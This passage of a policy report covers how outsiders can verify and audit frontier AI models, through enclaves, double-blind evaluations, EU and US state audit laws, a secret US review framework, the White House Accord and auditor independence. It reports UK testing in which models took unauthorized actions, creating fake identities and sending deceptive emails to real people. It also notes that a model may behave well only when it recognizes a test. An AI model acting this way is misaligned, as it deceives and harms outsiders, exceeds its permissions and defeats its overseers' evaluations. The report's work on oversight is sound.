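6. When a customer later sends a question, another enclave confirms that its model matches the fingerprint in the log, and returns the reply with a certificate.

This gives a similar result to a zero-knowledge proof without most of the extra calculation, but users have to trust the hardware as well as the mathematics. The prototype was still slow, because the enclaves Schnabl and colleagues rented from Amazon worked only with ordinary processors. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights at under two tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an AI chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The enclave only doubled the cost,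 and the ordinary processors accounted for the rest of the increase. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a finished version on suitable AI chips might cost as little as five times the normal price.

Compression also made the certificate less useful. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. An enclave can certify that a developer made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. If a company audited one and sold the other, customers would have to assume that they do.

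Newer chips have removed some of these limits. Nvidia's H100 can act as an enclave while losing less than 5% of its speed. But according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, enclaves were still unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale as of May 2026, because those models' weights take up several terabytes of memory.

Enclaves offer limited protection against a skilled attacker who can physically reach the chip. This is a problem for an audit because the developer being audited may own the building where the chip is kept. The developer and auditor could run the same test on chips from several makers, so that an attacker would have to break all of them to fake the result. But then the model and the test questions would be in several enclaves, and a flaw in any one could leak them.

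Companies have their own reasons to develop this hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes how it could protect model weights and make customers' data readable only on servers that can be verified as trustworthy. An auditor might be able to use equipment a company has already installed for its customers.

### OpenMined's trials

The nonprofit OpenMined makes PySyft, free software that lets outside researchers get answers to specific questions about a secret AI system without receiving a copy of it. The researcher first works with a mock version of the system or data, which has the same format but invented contents, then writes and submits a program that would answer the question. The owners decide whether to let the program run on the real system or data.

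Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, report a 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret data. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, which would probably take longer with real secrets and company lawyers.

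OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that in August 2026, AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the replies. Google DeepMind (2026) said this would keep the questions from anyone who might use them to prepare a model for the test.

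The trial showed that a leading developer's security and legal staff can accept such an arrangement. "Frontier-class" is a generous label, since Flash-Lite was a small, inexpensive model from the previous year. The secrecy also had a drawback, because a company can't point out an evaluator's marking errors if it can't see the replies.

In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a technical report on the method, both parties review and approve the code before it runs. But either party may redact the code it uploads, in which case the other approves code it can't fully read. The US institute CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the results will inform voluntary standards.

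### What outsiders still have to trust

| Method | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidential audit | Only what the auditor or company publishes | The auditor's honesty and judgment, and the company's records |
| Published fingerprint | Whether two files are identical | The company, about which file runs on its servers |
| Rerunning logged requests | Whether the replies fit the audited model | Whoever holds the copy of the model and does the rerunning, and the company's log |
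| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether the committed model gave a reply or earned a score | The proof software, and the author of the test |
| Trusted execution environment | Whether an enclave ran a particular model and test | The hardware maker, the chip's physical security, the enclave's software, and the author of the test |

Every method in the table still requires trust in whoever designed the test. The triage company could prove that its program met the overall limit on a particular set of records, but the proof would be just as valid if the company had picked the easiest records. It also would not reveal the problem with patients over 80 unless someone had thought to include that calculation.

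If the questions are also secret, readers can't judge the test themselves, so someone they trust has to read it for them. Schnabl and colleagues give this job to a regulator. The audit then depends on whether the regulator knows enough to recognize a weak test, which is harder to establish than whether a computer ran the test correctly.

Proofs don't prevent selective disclosure or an unfairly narrow scope. A company with ten valid certificates could publish only the best one, unless every test had to appear in the public log before anyone knew its result.

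A model may also behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. The proof would then correctly show that the model gave safe answers, but users would be wrong to expect safe answers outside the test.

These methods could still have strengthened part of METR's November assessment, which relied on Anthropic for the benchmark scores of its unreleased models. In principle, Anthropic could have made a cryptographic commitment to each model when employees first received it, run the benchmarks in an enclave and given METR the certificates, without showing anyone the weights. Nothing similar would have worked for the redacted analysis of what might slow Anthropic's research, because no calculation could prove that people had interpreted ambiguous measurements well.

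## What do governments require to be published, and what do they keep secret?

Cryptographic proofs and certificates from sealed hardware are useful to outsiders only if the company releases them. Governments can require companies to publish such results, as New York City does for bias audits of hiring tools. Only a few governments make developers of frontier models hire an outside auditor. The US government keeps the rules of its own testing program secret.

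The laws differ on whether an outside audit is compulsory, who may carry it out, what the public can read and what the company may remove before publication.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has some of the most detailed audit rules in force. It covers online platforms and search engines, including the algorithms that choose what users see, but not AI models as such. Under Article 37, any service that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor judges whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess how its recommendation system might spread illegal content. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

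Article 37 also limits who can do the audits. A firm may not audit a company if itSold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterward. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. It must have proven technical skill and experience in managing risk.

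The auditor must describe its methods and main findings, declare its interests and give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything but "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific fixes and a timetable. The company then has a month to adopt a written response explaining how it will carry out each recommendation, or why it won't and what it will do instead. Developers of frontier models have no such general duty, which may help explain why the Belfer Center found so few documented responses to evaluators' findings.

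Article 42 requires the company to publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It may first remove confidential information and anything that would expose security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. But the Commission and the national regulator receive the complete report, along with the company's reasons for the cuts.

A platform therefore can't veto publication, and a regulator can compare the two versions. Ordinary readers are worse off, because the platform makes the cuts itself and Article 42 doesn't require it to mark them in the public version. They have to rely on the regulator to notice if a platform has removed an embarrassing finding by calling it confidential.

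The reports are also slow to appear. If an audit covers a full year, its oldest evidence will be at least a year old when the auditor finishes, and up to three months older when the public sees it. This delay might be acceptable for a platform's complaints system, but many frontier models have successors within months.

### The EU's code for AI models

The EU AI Act imposes separate duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These duties are binding. Companies can show that they meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing the duties with fines.

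Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with two exceptions. A company can skip the evaluation if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. It can also do so if it has searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could make a search fail by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

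Under the code, evaluators must have adequate information security, have expertise in the risk they are testing for, and agree to protect commercial secrets. They don't have to reach a verdict against set criteria, so their work can be an evaluation without being an audit.

The code requires much less publication than the Digital Services Act. A company gives its full safety report on a model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. With its own report, it sends the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements. The code is supposed to leave evaluators in control of publishing their findings, but an evaluator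 that has signed a contract with a publication veto has given up much of that control.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on companies to describe their own work and doesn't require an outside audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one annually, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluators has to disclose that, so it can't as easily conceal the fact by saying nothing. But the law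 doesn't define who counts as a third-party evaluator, and the developer writes the summary.

California's law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without giving away the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The public therefore learns that something is missing and why, but the full text normally stays with the company. Under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms in the EU, the regulator sees the full text, but readers may not know that anything is missing. A law could easily require companies to explain their redactions publicly and also give the regulator the full text.

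California also withholds some information that developers give it. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public has no regular way to learn about models that run only inside a company.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 made it similar to California's SB 53, so it too requires publication but not an outside audit. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

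| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside check | Who qualifies | What the public gets | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Compulsory every year | Firms that meet rules on conflicts of interest, fees and expertise | The audit report and the company's response | Confidential information and details that could harm security or users; regulators see everything |
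| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | Expected, with two exceptions | Evaluators with expertise, good security and a duty of confidentiality | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| California SB 53 | In force | Not required | No definition | The company's framework and its summaries for each model | Trade secrets and security information, with an explanation |
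| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Not required | No definition | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |

The triage example shows how much the differences between these laws matter, although none was written for a hospital program. The program passed overall but failed the limit for patients over 80. Under the platform rules, the auditor could not give a fully positive opinion, and the company would have to publish the report and respond to the recommendations. Under California's rules, the company could summarize the audit in its own words, perhaps writing that an outside firm had assessed the program and that results varied by age. That would be true, but an 84-year-old with chest pain who read it would not know to ask for a second look.

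### New laws that call for auditors

Several American states went further in 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes new laws in Illinois, California and Virginia. The coalition supports such laws and advised legislators on some of them.

Illinois made the largest change with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year. The act also sets rules for access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must publish a safety framework, update it annually and issue transparency reports before they deploy new or modified frontier models. A developer that sells its models nationwide would probably find it impractical to have a separate audit for Illinois, so people in other states may benefit too.

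Two new California laws cover AI auditors. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars anyone not listed from offering or conducting an AI audit. In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

Members of both parties in Congress also introduced a bill in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. On September 15 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed parts of the bill. OpenAI had supported state laws on AI before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment. Its support makes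 the idea more likely to survive, though a company that backs only parts of a bill may hope to weaken the rest. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

| Law or bill | Status | Must developers have an audit? | Who may carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Yes, every year | An independent third party |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in 2026 | No | Working groups will propose standards |
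| California AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | No | Only auditors on the state registry |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | No | A commission will recommend licensing rules |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Yes, for the largest companies | An independent third party |

Requiring an audit does little if nobody has decided what the auditor should check. The Transparency Coalition calls a 2023 framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the only generally recognized one for managing AI risk. It is voluntary, and NIST is still updating it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), says that experts still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure, and agree little about which risks matter most. For the next few years, auditors may therefore mostly check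 whether a developer followed its own framework. This is still useful because outsiders usually can't check that now.

### The unpublished federal framework

The US government's main effort to check frontier models before release is a voluntary program. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), an order Donald Trump signed on June 2, gave officials 60 days to set it up.

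Officials' tasks included creating a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and setting a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

The order also called for a voluntary framework that would let developers:

- ask whether a model they are building is covered;
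- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners;
- help choose the partners who get early access.

The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory license. It requires the measuring process to be classified and calls for nondisclosure rules when the government handles a company's model, but it does not require the framework itself to be secret.

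Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished the framework on time but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4, the White House went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to take part.

The public knows about the framework mainly from leaks. Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it reportedly applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A group of officials from across the administration would review each model, and companies should submit versions that are nearly ready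 for launch.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to be left out, including the Chinese models that most worry the US government. Some smaller American developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, though others could gain from facing fewer obstacles.

The framework may also limit a company's own use of a model during the review. Nolan cites an Axios report that the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and restrictions on employees. If the report is right, the framework addresses the risks of models that companies use only internally, which most earlier proposals ignored. But the public can't tell whether these limits exist, whom they cover or whether anyone enforces them.

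When a company releases a new model, the public also cannot tell whether the government reviewed it and found nothing, reviewed it and found a fault that the company then fixed, or never reviewed it.

### Who wants it released

On September 9, 28 organizations asked Trump for the framework in a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The unusual mix of signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which generally favor free markets, and the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen, which are on the left. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some passages, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warned that sharing the text only with the largest companies could help them shape the market, and pointed out that Congress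 was trying to write AI laws without the framework.

The libertarian Cato Institute similarly argued that model evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims, and that nobody can rely on that opinion without knowing who gave it and what criteria they used. It added that secrecy makes people suspect that a company won approval through political connections, or that officials held back a model for political reasons. Cato would keep secret any details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but it sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model.

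A secret review can find a dangerous ability and lead a company to add a safeguard, even if the review gives the public no evidence. Cato therefore goes too far in concluding that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. Cato also asks how the public will know that a model has no serious misalignment. Publishing the framework might not answer that question, because the order's classified measurements cover only cyber abilities.

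### The government's reasons

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and had sued several agencies by early September (Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy, judged that they revealed the government's AI evaluation framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

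The group then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners, the program's legal basis, and the terms on which AI companies take part in a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. On October 30 the government refused the entire request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records totaling 60 pages and concluded that they could not release any part of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

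An index of the withheld records lists a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government cites three legal exemptions for it:

| Exemption | What it generally protects | How well it seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified national security information | Well for test methods and thresholds, less well for general procedures |
| 3 | Information that another law requires or allows agencies to withhold | Depends on the other law |
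| 5 | Privileged government communications, such as advice given before a decision | Poorly, if the document is the final policy |

Exemption 5 is the hardest to accept. Courts generally don't let agencies use it to withhold policies they have adopted, and officials discussed the July 31 policy with companies four days after its date. The government might reply that the text was still a draft.

Exemption 1 offers a stronger reason for secrecy. A list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would help a hostile state, and officials can show it to a few trusted companies without publishing it. The order also lets developers ask whether a model is covered, so the companies best placed to exploit a threshold can already learn which side of it they are on. This weakens another possible reason for secrecy, the fear that developers would keep their models just below a published threshold.

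None of this explains why all seven pages must stay secret. Knowing how long the review takes, which officials are responsible and how a company can appeal would hardly help an attacker. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can read the withheld records in private and order the government to release whatever the exemptions don't cover. The lawsuit could therefore let someone neutral decide what stays secret, which Anthropic's redaction terms with METR don't provide for.

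### The testing center that stopped publishing

The Commerce Department's specialist testing center used to publish some of its findings. Until recently it was called CAISI, but it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

In November the Associated Press reported that, according to two former officials, CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). The officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. Critics feared that the White House or the industry could get the center's findings softened. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money.

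The center needs both. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director was fired in April within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been filling in since.

An earlier account presents the change as a management decision. In October a White House official told The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. The White House did not answer the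 Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It replied with a general statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report from his science advisers on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

CAISSI has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress were already asking why in August. This is a stronger reason for concern than the center's lack of independence from the administration, which it never had, since the commerce secretary serves at the president's pleasure. The Commerce official said Kratsios and Cairncross had been involved since about April, so the White House could have influenced the decision to stop publishing. The timing doesn't prove that it did, and the center could have stopped for more ordinary reasons, such as its tiny budget or lack of a permanent director.

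Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government tester can work with companies and still publish awkward results. In August, Nolan reported the institute's finding that two models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The finding embarrassed the institute as well as the companies, because the institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards for the tests.

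### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should establish:

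1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

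This structure is sensible, and large companies already use something similar for their finances. The fourth layer also lets the auditor communicate directly with the board, which the AI Evaluator Forum had asked for earlier that month.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The Super Intelligence Force that follows up on the accord has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

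The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published dates it had agreed with the companies. They appear in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
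| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

The dates make the promises easier to check, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. An audit at even the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels takes weeks to a few months, so a board committee that meets in January may have little from the auditor to review. The deadline for hiring the auditor is also a month before the deadline for the standards. Companies often hire an auditor early, but here each company will write the internal standards that the auditor may then use to judge it. A company that sets lenient standards could pass more easily than a stricter rival with safer models.

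The accord also does not define what makes an auditor independent. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act restricts auditors' other services to the company, their fees and their length of service, but the accord's four layers include no comparable rules. Because the third layer allows an "auditor or evaluator", a company might satisfy it with a few weeks of testing that ends without a verdict. OpenAI has already presented its six-week pilot with embedded assessors as part of its work under the accord.

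As of November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies keep their promises. The public will have trouble checking this itself, because the roadmap is the only item on the December list that companies must announce. A company could hire an auditor on time, give the findings to its board, and fix all or none of the faults without publishing any of the report.

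## Does it matter who pays and chooses the auditor?

Under the White House accord, each AI company is to hire its own auditor. In most auditing, too, the organization being audited chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next time. An auditor that wants to be rehired might therefore be lenient with its client. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from a field experiment with factories in western India, where researchers could check the facts with their own measurements.

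### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, samples the plant's air and water emissions, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and often paid too little to cover the sampling. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000.

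Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these terms for about half of the 473 plants in their study. At 233 randomly chosen plants, they did four things over two years:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
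3. They sent engineering colleges on unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how well their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of these plants too. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

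Under the new terms, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Judging by the figures, at most two-thirds of the readings reported as legal under the old system were actually legal, compared with at most 92% under the new one. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants under the new terms, so better auditors signing up can't explain the improvement.

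About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new terms. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, had cut the most. Duflo and colleagues think plants responded because they knew the regulator would now get reliable reports. This explanation doesn't depend on the public reading the reports, which suggests that a closed audit can change conduct if someone with the power to punish reads it and has reason to believe it.

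### How far the comparison goes

The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the effect, because every plant in the treatment group got all four. The researchers also give reasons to think that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a generous fee but no back-checks could keep the money and still take a bribe. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, which would work against the back-checks. And an auditor chosen at random still needs a fee that covers the cost of taking samples. There is some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. But anyone who proposes only one of the changes for AI, such as a central fund from which companies pay auditors they have picked, can't assume it would achieve the same 80% effect.

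AI audits are also harder to back-check. A second team can rerun a benchmark, but much of METR's November assessment consisted of interpreting ambiguous evidence, and two honest teams might interpret it differently. Paying auditors to agree with the checkers would then reward conformity. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever employs the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. This could suit AI quite well, since a regulator could have a developer train a hidden fault into one of several models and pay the auditor partly for finding it.

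Gujarat's regulator was also unusually willing to act. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Frontier developers have faced nothing comparable, so an honest audit might change their behavior less. The experiment used 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas few organizations are qualified to audit a frontier model.

Finally, many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have made up their numbers, and there is no such evidence against evaluators of frontier models. These evaluators are more likely to soften a sentence or avoid asking a question than to invent results, and repeating the measurements wouldn't reveal that. The experiment is strong evidence that the same auditor will report more honestly on better terms, but it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in AI.

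### Anthropic and Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as one of its embedded evaluators. Accenture's AI unit, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Faculty was an independent British startup with about 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it in January. Faculty's chief executive was to become Accenture's chief technology officer, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026).

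Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each "expect to invest at least $1 billion" over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) described the companies as committing the money, which is stronger than expecting to invest it. The sums are very large for auditing. Each company would spend an average of at least $200 million a year, while Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more. Most of the money is presumably for staff and new methods.

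Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. In the same announcement, it said pooled or government funding would be better but neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

The two companies also do a lot of other business together. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the companies were forming a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Accenture is therefore evaluating a product that it uses and is paid to help others use.

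This gives Accenture some reason to look hard for faults, because it would suffer if Claude harmed its clients. It has much less reason to want them published, because a client who read about one might cancel a Claude project that Accenture was running. The conflict of interest probably threatens what the public learns more than what Anthropic learns.

According to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter published the same day, an evaluator should not:

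- belong to a frontier AI company or be governed by one;
- have other significant commercial business with one;
- accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture seems to fall far short of the second condition. Some evidence from finance suggests that this condition matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

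Anthropic's explanation for paying Accenture directly is partly reasonable, since one company can't create a government fund. It could perhaps have invited its rivals to start a pool, or put the money in a trust it didn't control. But the lack of a fund doesn't explain why Anthropic picked a firm it does so much other business with. In Anthropic's favor, it also admitted METR, an evaluator with no such business ties to it, the following month.

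### METR and its donors

METR takes no payment from AI companies. Its listed donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. It can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Barnes, once described a looser policy in *Quick takes* that limited these donations to less than half of METR's funding and excluded senior decision-makers at AI companies.

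AVERI has a similar rule against taking cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. When asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for AVERI's August test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

METR uses its free access to AI companies' models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing that access would set back more than its evaluations. The EU's code of practice reduces this dependence slightly. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) explains that the code's signatories have to let outside evaluators test their riskiest models free of charge. Access for METR's other work remains voluntary.

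Refusing payment also leaves the company free to choose its auditor. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, but it decides whether to give METR access and whether to invite it back. METR has acknowledged that its wish to stay on good terms with companies affected some of its editorial decisions, and donor funding can't remove that pressure.

Donors can also create pressures. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that had given it $8.5 million the year before. Epoch AI is a research group, not an auditor, but it designed the index that METR used to measure Anthropic's progress. An evaluator with one dominant donor might hesitate to publish findings the donor would dislike, or might study whatever the donor finds interesting.

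Philanthropic funding may also be too small and unpredictable to pay for compulsory audits. Illinois now requires each frontier developer to have an audit every year. It would be odd for charities to pay for these audits when the developers could easily afford them.

### Evaluators' social ties

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think METR and similar groups are too close to AI companies, even without taking their money. According to Curi, one of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

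METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. This answers the complaint about that investigation, but if METR investigated OpenAI again, it would still need to disclose the connection or assign somebody else. Others in the field told Curi that AI research has always been a small community, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. That is true, and someone who has worked at Anthropic will know which records to ask for. An evaluator who hopes to work there next, or who still owns its shares, is more worrying.

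In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds ties among the evaluators themselves, with some of the same names recurring across the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organizations. A METR board member, for instance, was a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another group, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and run the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds have supported METR. Bak-Coleman traces much of this network, excluding a few members such as CDT, to money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its followers consider advanced AI a threat to human survival.

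These complaints point to two different biases. Having friends and former colleagues at a company might make an evaluator too lenient, while believing that AI could kill everyone might make it too alarmist. The two biases would not fully cancel out, because an evaluator might judge a particular company's conduct too gently and still exaggerate the danger of AI in general. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against simple leniency. Bak-Coleman calls claims that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank", so he objects partly to what these groups study.

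Shared beliefs probably influence which questions evaluators ask more than how honestly they answer them. A group that cares most about losing control of AI may never test whether a model treats job applicants fairly. Shared donors and staff also make a second opinion less useful, because evaluators from the same network may all miss the same problems.

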